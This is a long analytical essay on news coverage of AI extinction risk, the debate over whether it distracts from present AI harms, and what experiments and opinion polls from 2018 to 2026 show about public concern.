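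Research on other kinds of journalism supports both worries to some extent. Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021), in *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, found that American newspapers gave less coverage to safety recalls by carmakers that had advertised more with them. This is evidence that company money can reduce coverage of a product's dangers, although advertising is not the same as a grant or a licence. Scott, Bunce and Wright (2019), in *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism*, found that foundations did not try to dictate content at nonprofit newsrooms covering international affairs, but that their money led to more long articles on a few subjects the foundations cared about.

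Suppose a newsroom publishes 100 stories about AI in a year, 10 of them about extinction. A donor-funded fellow then writes 20 more, 5 of them about extinction. The share of extinction stories rises only from 10 to 12.5 percent, but their number rises by 50 percent. If agenda-setting works for this subject, the extra stories could make extinction seem more important to readers, even if every story is accurate and fair and no donor changed a word.

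How often this happens depends on what the newsroom would have published without the money. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares many of the donors' fears, told potential donors in November 2025 that he was not sure Tarbell's field needed more investment, because there was more technology reporting every day. He is probably right about events like Coxon's resignation, which broadcasters would have covered regardless of who paid their reporters. A story about seven subpoenas takes longer to find and attracts fewer viewers, so it is more likely to go unreported unless someone pays a reporter to look for it.

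## How much coverage was about extinction, and whether it distracted from present harms

The distraction claim is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Natasha Lennard applied it to the executives' warnings of September 2026, but its best-known versions date from 2023. On 31 March 2023, two days after the Future of Life Institute released its pause letter, four researchers whose work the letter had cited replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" are real and present, and that they come from the people and companies that deploy automated systems. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*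 that the four agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those proposals.

In June, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial in Nature, took the same side. It argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine drives countries to compete for it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating technology companies. It also objected that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. An essay in Scientific American listed some of the present harms that concerned such critics, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, housing discrimination and wage theft by software that manages workers.

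Before the pause letter, AI experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) had already said that stories about superintelligence might distract people from pressing issues. One of them said that Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark's vivid thought experiments had made superintelligence very easy to talk about, but that this did not make it the greatest risk.

Price and Connelly (2023) replied to the editorial that July in *Nature and the Machines*. Their abstract argued that an influential journal ought to consider the consequences of being wrong, and that Nature had "manifestly failed" to do so. Their objection shows how much the distraction claim depends on the risk itself, which counting articles cannot settle. Some loss of attention to other harms may be worth accepting if AI could really cause extinction, but any loss is a waste if it could not. In *AI Poses Doomsday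 Risks*, an August 2023 essay for Time, Brauner and Chan doubted that anyone had to choose between addressing present harms and preventing extinction, because work on AI's current problems could also help with the latter.

Extinction stories might displace news stories about present harms, and they might also make readers worry less about those harms. These two effects need separate evidence, and neither is inevitable. An editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about football instead of one about facial recognition, or may decide that AI deserves more coverage of every kind.

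### Newspapers before ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, American newspapers seldom made extinction the subject of a story, and their mentions of it were vague. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) examined a random sample of 399 articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, published between January 2009 and 16 September 2018 in USA Today, the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Post and the Washington Post. About 53 percent discussed a benefit of AI and 48 percent a risk. The most common risks were the technology's own shortcomings, job losses and loss of privacy. The study classified 34 articles, or 8.5 percent, as mainly about "threat", a category that could include threats short of extinction.

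The coders also rated how specifically each article discussed each risk. Misuse, ethical problems, job losses, privacy and shortcomings all scored higher than any of the benefits, while threats to human existence scored low. Someone who read these newspapers for ten years could learn in some detail how people might lose their jobs or privacy to software, but would have read about extinction mostly as a general possibility. That fits how Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings spread, as single quotations with little of the reasoning behind them.

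Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, analysed 3,098 articles from the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo published between January 2010 and May 2021. They used software to sort articles with similar vocabulary into 14 clusters, which they labelled as frames, such as healthcare, weapons and governance. They also searched for words that signal four risks: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and misinformation. About 55 percent of the articles referred to at least one, with biased data appearing in 931 articles and surveillance in 756. References to these four risks became more common over the decade.

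Extinction was not one of the four risks, and none of the 14 clusters is about it, so Nguyen and Hekman's work cannot show how often it appeared. Some of the relevant articles may be in the largest cluster, "Robots in Culture", whose 691 articles share words such as "fiction" and "novel". Their figures do show that two years before the warnings of spring 2023, more than half of the AI stories in these outlets already mentioned the kinds of present harm that critics would later accuse the press of neglecting.

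In the year before ChatGPT, three of the most influential American newspapers almost never mentioned extinction in their coverage of AI. For *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), coders read 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. The main finding was that the coverage was cautious. Grand promises were rare, complaints that AI had not delivered what was promised were more common, and 90 percent of the articles concentrated on the present. Over half mentioned AI's technical limits, and about a quarter mentioned bias or inequality. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity, and only five mentioned massive job losses. The word "superintelligence" hardly occurred, and journalists who used it tended to criticise it.

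The sample includes an opinion piece by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two of the four researchers who later answered the pause letter. They objected to companies that claimed to be building some kind of super-intelligence, and urged people to act "to prevent this distraction and cool the fever-pitch hype". The country's leading dailies were printing very little about extinction at the time, which suggests that these critics were reacting less to the newspapers than to the industry and its admirers.

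Content analyses also support Nature's complaint that executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Chuan and colleagues found that 65 percent of articles cited someone from a company and 29 percent cited a scientist. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, 155 of the 208 articles cited someone from business and 8 cited an activist. When everyone cited had a stake in the product under discussion, 71 percent of articles stressed benefits, compared with 12 percent when no one cited had such a stake. But the industry had this advantage years before extinction became a regular subject, and used it mostly in cheerful stories about products, so doomsday talk may have added to executives' influence but cannot have created it.

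### Coverage from 2022 to 2024

AI news grew enormously after ChatGPT's release. Vicsek and colleagues also counted every article with AI as a main subject in the same three dailies from 2010 to 2024. The number peaked in 2019, fell for a few years and then rose sharply in 2023. With that much growth, the share of AI coverage about present harms could fall even as the number of such stories reached a new high.

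The most useful estimate of extinction's share of coverage comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They used 41 search terms to find more than 1.2 million links to online articles in English from January 2022 to October 2024. After removing company blogs and other sites that were not national news outlets, they were able to collect the text of 42,853 articles. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the articles that reported a negative effect of AI, summarise each effect and assign it to a category. It found negative effects in 16,312 articles from 27 countries. An article could count in several categories.

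| Category of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | job losses, deception, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | over-reliance, effects on mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | sexual images, violent or abusive content | 8.3% |
| Existential | human extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
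| Environmental | energy and water use, mining | 1.9% |

Extinction and loss of control thus appeared in about 1,180 articles. That is less than 3 percent of all 42,853 articles, including those that reported nothing bad about AI. The higher figure is the share among only the articles that did report something bad. Allaham and colleagues called existential risks a "small but not entirely insignificant part" of coverage and thought that journalists cared more about tangible risks than about what public figures said of superintelligence.

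Even if all 1,180 articles about extinction had replaced articles about bias, surveillance or another present harm, that would have affected only 7 percent of the negative coverage in the sample. The true figure must be lower, since many articles about extinction also discuss other harms. This is hard to reconcile with Nature's description of doomsday talk as "dominating" the debate, at least if the debate means ordinary news articles.

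However, the 7 percent is an average over 34 months. The share may have been much higher for several weeks in the spring of 2023, and the editors of Nature were writing at the end of those weeks. The figure also counts a front-page story the same as a short item. Allaham and colleagues could not collect about three-quarters of the articles they wanted because of paywalls, sign-up pages and dead links. The New York Times, which charges its readers, published Kevin Roose's conversation with the Bing chatbot and the news of Geoffrey Hinton's resignation, so a sample of mostly free articles probably misses some of the most influential coverage of that spring.

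The classification also had errors. The researchers compared GPT-4o's choices with their own on 1,060 summaries and judged that it had put about 15 percent into a wrong and irrelevant category. They kept only the six categories in which the model had found at least 70 percent of the cases that people found. The decimal places mean little with errors of that size, but existential risk would still be far behind job losses, deception and privacy.

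João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes all five extinction warnings of spring 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, all three papers compared AI with nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. The researchers described the coverage as a "technological drama" in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over a technology that is certain to arrive but could turn out in many ways. Their finding concerns how journalists told the story, not how often they mentioned extinction. It does not conflict with a share of 7 percent, because a newspaper can return to the same comparison for years in only a small part of its AI coverage.

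Magalhães's criticism of the press resembles the distraction claim. He thought that journalists had served the interests of large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who called for radical resistance to the way companies were rolling it out. On this view, those people got too little space because of an assumption found in ordinary business stories as much as in frightening ones, so coverage of extinction was not the main cause. Some of the people who warned of extinction rejected that assumption completely. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay in Time, for example, made the radical demand that governments shut down the largest AI projects.

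### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

Across the 27 countries, outlets on the right wrote somewhat more about existential risk than outlets on the left (9.1 percent of articles compared with 6.8 percent) and less about AI's effect on the environment (0.7 percent compared with 2.4 percent). Outlets at both ends of the political spectrum covered almost every kind of risk more than the least politically biased outlets did.

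A companion study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), used similar methods on 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period, and compared 69 American outlets by political leaning. It used seven categories of risk from a repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with no separate category for extinction. The category "AI system safety, failures and limitations" covers both machines that might destroy humanity and chatbots that make mistakes. About 20 percent of the American articles fell into that category, but not necessarily all of them were about extinction.

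Within the category, right-leaning outlets emphasised AI that might "annihilate" humankind or escape human control, while left-leaning ones emphasised the crude safeguards on ChatGPT. The researchers gave these as examples and did not count them, but the examples are consistent with the left-right difference in the 27-country figures.

The American figures are mixed on whether extinction stories pushed out stories about present harms. If they did, the outlets that covered extinction most might be expected to cover other harms least. Right-leaning outlets covered economic and environmental harm in 25.7 percent of their articles, compared with 36.7 percent for left-leaning outlets. But they covered discrimination and toxic content in 36.1 percent, compared with 24.9 percent for left-leaning outlets.

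That second difference is less reassuring for critics such as Gebru than it looks, because right-leaning and left-leaning outlets meant different things by discrimination. Right-leaning outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had drawn the American founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on software that turned down mortgage applicants of colour, and on a woman eight months pregnant whom police wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition match. A high count of articles about discrimination therefore doesn't necessarily mean much coverage of harms such as wrongful arrest. Political outlook probably explains both sets of choices better than competition for space between extinction and other subjects does.

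Coverage also varied with local concerns. Economic and environmental harm appeared in 44.6 percent of the South African articles but 25.1 percent of the Israeli ones. That gap of 19.5 percentage points is several times larger than extinction's share in the 27-country sample.

### Why the counts differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from how researchers counted. Imagine an article about police who arrest the wrong man because of a facial-recognition error. In the last paragraph, a scientist says that AI might one day wipe out humanity. Under the various coding rules, the article would count as follows:

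- Chuan and colleagues could record both risks, and would probably mark the remark about humanity as unspecific.
- Nguyen and Hekman would pick up the surveillance or the bias but not the extinction.
- In the 27-country study, the article would count once under legal risks and once under existential risks, as if the two had been equally prominent.
- In the six-country study, the scientist's remark would go under system safety, together with software faults.
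- Vicsek and colleagues would leave the article out unless AI came up in the headline or the first paragraph.

The 27-country study's figure of 7 percent probably overstates the share of articles that were mainly about extinction, because it includes passing mentions. Researchers who read only headlines would make the opposite error, because they would miss such mentions. Vicsek and colleagues noted that many researchers read only headlines after ChatGPT's release because there were too many articles to read in full. Some of those studies suggested that the press had begun to emphasise risks more, while another found that positive coverage still prevailed.

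The choice of newspapers also makes a large difference. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, 58 percent of the Wall Street Journal's articles mainly stressed AI's benefits, compared with 29 percent of the Washington Post's. A study that added a business newspaper would therefore find more hopeful coverage, even if the coverage itself hadn't changed. Search terms matter too. Chuan and colleagues searched for the phrase "artificial intelligence", whereas a list of 41 terms also finds articles about particular products and techniques, which are less likely to discuss the fate of humanity.

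None of these researchers set out to test whether extinction stories displaced others. They would have to follow the same outlets from week to week to see whether stories about bias, surveillance and jobs became rarer as extinction stories became more common. They would also have to compare this with what happens when another subject, such as an election or a war, suddenly fills the news, since that takes space from everything else.

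The latest sample ends in October 2024, six months before *AI 2027* came out and almost two years before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The samples also contain only written articles, while the warnings of September 2026 reached many people through NBC, ABC, CNN and Fox News. An evening bulletin fits only a few stories, so extinction could displace other AI news there more easily than on a newspaper's website. The low share of extinction coverage in 2022–2024 is therefore a poor guide to what viewers saw in the weeks after Coxon's thread.

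### What extinction headlines did to readers' concern

Experiments provide more direct evidence about readers. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim on 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. They ran one experiment with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, a second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and a third with 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part more than once, and each sample was balanced for gender and political ideology.

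Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential threats from AI. A second group read five about its immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality or sensationalism.

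Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question mixed up likelihood and severity, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The June experiment repeated all three questions, partly to check the earlier results.

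The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, they should have lowered ratings of those harms, which would appear as negative numbers in the lower part of this table.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
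|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
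| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some differences by luck, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

Only one of the seven results for immediate harms is negative. In May, people who had read extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which fits the distraction claim, though the adjusted p-value narrowly missed the usual threshold. The larger June experiment, which used the same question, found a small rise. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. If extinction headlines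 do make present harms seem less serious, the effect among these Americans was probably no more than 0.2 points out of ten.

The same caution applies to the positive results. In February, the extinction headlines also made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, but that effect was weaker in June and no longer clear after the adjustment. The results suggest that the two kinds of concern at least do not compete, but give only slight support to the idea that each increases the other.

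Participants also took present harms more seriously to begin with. In June, whichever headlines they had read, they rated AI as less capable of causing existential risks than immediate ones, and rated existential risks as less likely. Yet they rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about the same, though someone who took human extinction literally should consider it worse than biased software or a wave of misinformation. Perhaps participants did not picture the catastrophe as everyone dying, or perhaps they gave high ratings to anything that sounded bad. Their agreement that an existential catastrophe would have a large impact may therefore mean less than it seems to.

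### How far the experiments reach

Hoes and Gilardi made their test of the distraction claim fairer by using real stories, writing down their predictions and repeating their own work. But distraction often means forgetting about something, and their questionnaire could hardly detect that because it asked every participant about immediate harms by name. If someone had spent a month reading about superintelligence and had stopped thinking about biased hiring software, the question would remind them of it, and they could then give it a high score. Researchers could detect forgetting better by asking an open question, such as what worries people most about AI, before mentioning any harms.

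Agenda-setting works through repetition, but these participants read five headlines in one sitting. Months of extinction stories might have effects that five headlines don't, or they might have less effect if people tire of the subject. The experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities. They also took place in 2024, when many participants, including many in the group that read no headlines, had presumably already heard the warnings of the previous spring.

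Comparing people who read about extinction with people who read nothing also misses part of the distraction claim, because an extinction story may replace one about present harms. Testing for that effect requires comparing people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms. Suppose a story about wrongful arrests raises concern about present harms by half a point and an extinction story leaves it unchanged. If an editor replaces the first story with the second, readers' concern doesn't fall, but they miss the half-point increase. Such swaps were probably uncommon in 2022–2024, given the small share of extinction coverage in the 27-country sample, though nobody has counted them.

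Some reactions to the experiments went further than the evidence. Hoes announced on social media that people consistently put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepted the result and concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true", but objected to Hoes's phrase as "totally inappropriate". The phrase makes the result slightly more credible, because a researcher who thinks of extinction as science fiction had no obvious motive to clear extinction stories of blame. Hoes was more careful in a statement from the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

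That wording does not rule out distraction among people other than readers. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants about signing a petition for responsible AI development, but they judged the distraction claim by ratings of concern. A voter can worry about both biased software and extinction, but a newspaper with one AI reporter, or a legislative committee with time for one hearing, has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi did not survey editors or legislators, and Gebru and her colleagues most wanted to win back the attention of regulators.

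## What polls show about public expectations

Experiments such as Hoes and Gilardi's measure how a few headlines change people's answers immediately afterwards. Opinion polls can follow the public for years, but they cannot separate the effect of the press from that of other events. Pollsters have to repeat the same question to show any change, and most of the percentages that reach headlines come from questions they asked only once. Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, warns that comparable opinion data on AI over long periods is rare.

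### Before ChatGPT

The best baseline is a survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, for which the polling company YouGov interviewed 2,000 American adults in June 2018, four months before Vox launched Future Perfect. Respondents judged the long-run effect on humanity of machines that could do almost all of today's paid work better than the typical person. Twelve percent chose the worst answer, "extremely bad", whose wording included possible human extinction. Another 22 percent expected the effect to be bad on balance, and 26 percent expected it to be good.

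In 2018, about one American in eight expected something like catastrophe from advanced AI, before explanatory journalists had taken up the subject. They could have got the idea from Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings in 2014, or from the 1984 film *The Terminator*.

The 12 percent figure counts only people who chose extinction over every other outcome. Someone who saw a one-in-ten chance of extinction but otherwise expected good results would have picked a different answer. Later polls asked whether people were concerned about extinction, which is much easier to say yes to, so their figures of 40 percent or more do not mean that fear had more than tripled since 2018.

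Both before and after ChatGPT's release, Pew Research Center has asked the broader question of whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022, two weeks after the release, to 52 percent by August 2023. It has changed little since, at 50 percent in June 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults (Pew Research Center, 2026).

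Pew's question does not mention extinction, so the poll cannot show what caused the 14-point jump in worry. The jump came in the same months as the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement, but in those months millions of people also first used a chatbot, and newspapers wrote about students cheating and jobs under threat.

### One question from 2023 to 2026

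YouGov has the most useful series on extinction itself, which asks people how concerned they are that AI will bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". It first asked Americans in early April 2023, within about two weeks of the pause letter. It asked again that November (1,989 adults; YouGov, 2023) and in late 2024, in a survey that the trade site MarketingProfs summarised. YouGov reported two readings from 2025, and YouGov (2026) added another in spring 2026.

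| Interviews | People | Very or somewhat concerned | Extinction in the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | Just after the pause letter |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% | The same, with a redesigned survey |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | OpenAI's board had just dismissed Sam Altman |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | A quiet period |
| March 2025 | about 1,100 | 37% | Just before *AI 2027* |
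| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | Nearly three months after *AI 2027* |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | Six months after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |

The fall from 46 percent to 36 percent is the largest change in the table. Every sample differs a little from the population by luck, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For a percentage it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share and n is the number of people. For the gap between two separate samples, one adds the two terms under the root:

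√(0.46 × 0.54 / 20,810 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 1,110) ≈ 0.015

The standard error of the difference between the two surveys is about 1.5 percentage points, nearly all of it from the smaller one. A ten-point drop is more than six times that size, so chance alone would almost never produce it.

This formula treats each survey as a simple random sample, but YouGov surveys volunteers who have joined its panel, then gives some answers more weight so that the sample resembles the country. Weighting makes the results less precise. For a survey of 1,132 people in March 2025, YouGov (2025) reported a margin of error of 4 points, which implies a standard error of about 2 points. With that standard error, the drop is still about five standard errors.

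Question order is a more serious worry. In the first poll, in April 2023, people reached the extinction question just after answering one about AI overtaking human intelligence and another about pausing AI development, which quoted the pause letter on "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics on social media complained that this primed people to be afraid. In response, YouGov ran a second poll a few days later that dropped the intelligence question, moved the pause question to the end, let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible, and listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of human extinction. The result was again 46 percent.

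Question order is therefore unlikely to have inflated the first figure by much. The later figures come from longer surveys about AI. In spring 2026, the extinction question was the last of the 30 questions YouGov published, and it came after a list of 15 worrying things AI might do. If the late 2024 survey had a similar layout, the order should have made people more concerned, so it does not easily explain why they were less concerned.

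Concern about extinction fell as the subject dropped out of the news. Pew's broader measure of worry about AI stayed about level over the same period, which suggests that people lost interest in this particular danger rather than simply warming to AI. However, Gallup's survey with Bentley University recorded two years of improving attitudes to AI before they cooled in 2026, especially among young adults (Gallup, 2026). The lower fear of extinction could therefore have been part of a generally friendlier mood. Chatbot mistakes, such as recommending glue on pizza, may also have calmed people more than any change in newspaper coverage.

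The rise in 2025 fits the coverage less well. Concern about extinction went from 37 percent in March to 43 percent in June, a change of between two and three standard errors, so it is probably real. *AI 2027* came out between the two polls, but it is hard to believe that a scenario on a website, even with a New York Times column about it, caused a six-point rise. People had become more negative about AI in general, and YouGov's other measures rose too. The share who expected AI's effects on society to be negative went from 40 to 47 percent, and the shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology and the loss of human creativity each rose by five points.

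The next poll, in the spring of 2026, followed the bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares and the October call for a ban on superintelligence. The result was 45 percent. A survey of 1,100 people can't distinguish that from 43 percent or detect a true rise of two or three points, so the book may have persuaded several million people without measurably changing the results.

The timing of the surveys limits what they can show about the effect of news coverage. YouGov's series began after the pause letter, so nobody knows how many people would have said they were concerned in February 2023. To measure the effect of a burst of coverage, pollsters need a survey from just before it, but such bursts are hard to predict.

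### Polls after the September 2026 warnings

Within weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, pollsters published new figures. Most came from questions they had not asked before, so the results show how worried people were but not whether worry had increased.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published that September, reported that concern among liberals had risen from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent, while among conservatives it had gone from 45 to 44 percent. About a quarter of American adults call themselves liberal, so a 19-point rise among them would by itself add about five points to the national figure. The comparison covers more than three years, and Coxon's thread came at the very end of that period.

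Some of the political gap opened before President Trump called the warnings a hoax. In August 2023 there was almost no gap. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's item on a YouGov survey of registered voters, reported that 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. In late February 2026, at least six months before Trump's remark, YouGov asked 2,177 people about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 46 percent of Democrats were concerned, compared with 37 percent of Republicans. The questions differ, but the direction of the gap had reversed.

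The gap between liberals and conservatives is hard to explain if coverage of extinction caused the concern. In the 27-country sample of articles from 2022 to 2024, right-leaning outlets wrote about existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones. If people mainly learned this fear from what they read, conservatives should have become more worried than liberals. YouGov's figures do not show why liberals changed. They may have come to distrust the companies and their ties to the Trump administration, or they may dislike data centres.

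By the second half of September, the partisan split over AI risk was wide. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, prompted by the same week of warnings, reported growing worry in Britain too.

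Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, had the highest figure of the month. It found that 38 percent of adults were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Fifty-three percent said AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, little changed since March.

That is one of the few questions that pollsters asked both before and after the September warnings, and the answers hardly changed. The question is about daily life, so someone could become much more afraid that superintelligence threatens human survival without changing their view of chatbots at work. Still, if three weeks of alarming television had turned the public against AI in general, this is one of the questions where answers should have changed.

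In Quinnipiac's poll, 30 percent of respondents wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported more support for slowing down than for stopping, along with optimism about scientific advances and worry about jobs. In October, 64 percent of adults told AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, that AI was developing too fast. The executives' call for a slowdown had been in the news for weeks by then, but a single poll cannot show whether it persuaded anyone.

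### How wording changes the answer

Polls have found that between one in eleven and three in four Americans take extinction by AI seriously, depending on the question. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked about 2,400 adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a set period. In 2025, Yahoo and YouGov asked 1,770 adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity someday. Jain (2026) reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

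| What people agreed with | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | 2023 | 9% |
| Extinction by AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | 2023 | 22% |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | June 2026 | 27% |
| Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | April 2026 | 45% |
| AI is likely to destroy humanity someday | October 2025 | 53% |
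| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% |

Some of these differences are reasonable, since more can happen in 50 years than in ten, and more still by "someday". Concern also differs from expectation. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent may truthfully answer that it is unlikely and still be very concerned, as people are about a 2 percent chance that a plane will crash. Someone else may think machines are bound to replace humanity in ten thousand years and feel no concern. The concern question is also unclear about whether people should say how worried they are now or how bad extinction would be if it happened.

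The difference between "could" and "will" also matters. Quinnipiac asked about a possible danger, whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, while YouGov asked whether AI will end the human race. People with no opinion account for roughly nine of the 28 points between the two polls. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 18 percent were not sure, and about 54 percent of the rest were concerned. Only about 2 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer.

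The gap between 27 percent and 53 percent is harder to explain, since both questions asked whether the event was likely. Registered voters differ from adults in general, and going extinct may sound more final than being destroyed, but neither difference seems enough to double the figure. Many people probably have no fixed estimate and come up with one when asked.

Other answers in the Yahoo survey also suggest this. Sixty-one percent thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. Since 61 and 53 add up to 114, at least 14 percent must have thought it likely that AI would never be smarter than people and also that it would destroy them. These views are compatible, because a machine less intelligent than people could still destroy them if it controlled missiles. But Nick Bostrom, Piper and Yudkowsky made a different argument, and the overlap suggests that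 some people who agree with their conclusion have never come across their reasoning.

Naming a cause also makes people more worried. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 43 percent were concerned about the end of the human race in general, but 46 percent were concerned about AI ending it and 66 percent about nuclear weapons ending it. The first figure should be at least as high as the others, because it covers every cause. YouGov attributed the result to an error that Tversky and Kahneman found in professional forecasters, who judged an event more likely when it was described in more detail. In the same poll, 25 percent of Americans were at least "somewhat concerned" about an alien invasion, which suggests that people choose that answer readily.

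AI ranked fifth of the nine causes on that list, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change, and just ahead of an act of God. The poll was taken within weeks of the pause letter, near the height of the coverage. Reporters who wrote only that nearly half of Americans feared extinction by AI were accurate, but their readers would have learned more from the ranking.

Headlines about polling also varied in September 2026. On 16 September, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune published *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which reported that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. Both were probably describing a Politico poll that Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* summed up as being about the odds of extinction. The difference in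 wording matters because people can see a risk without being afraid of it.

### Belief and salience

In The Argument's poll of 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. Jain calculated that a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

If 27 percent of voters thought extinction likely and 25 percent thought so without putting AI in their top two, only about 2 percent held that belief and also ranked AI that highly. They make up about a third of the voters who put AI in their top two, though rounding makes this share uncertain by ten points or so. The belief was nearly as common among other voters, at 27 percent (25 out of 94). Most voters who ranked AI highly evidently had other reasons, perhaps jobs or data centres.

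Jain's headline claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. Someone who cannot pay the rent and can list only two concerns may choose prices and health care but still worry about AI. People may also think that extinction is likely but distant, or that they cannot prevent it by voting.

After eight years of explanatory articles, a bestseller and several open letters, about one voter in seventeen ranked AI among their top two issues. The poll came three months before the networks led their programmes with the risk of extinction from AI, so it is a fair baseline for measuring the agenda-setting effect of the September coverage. Repeating the question would show whether AI had moved up the list. Any rise could also reflect the arguments about data centres and the congressional election campaign of the same weeks.

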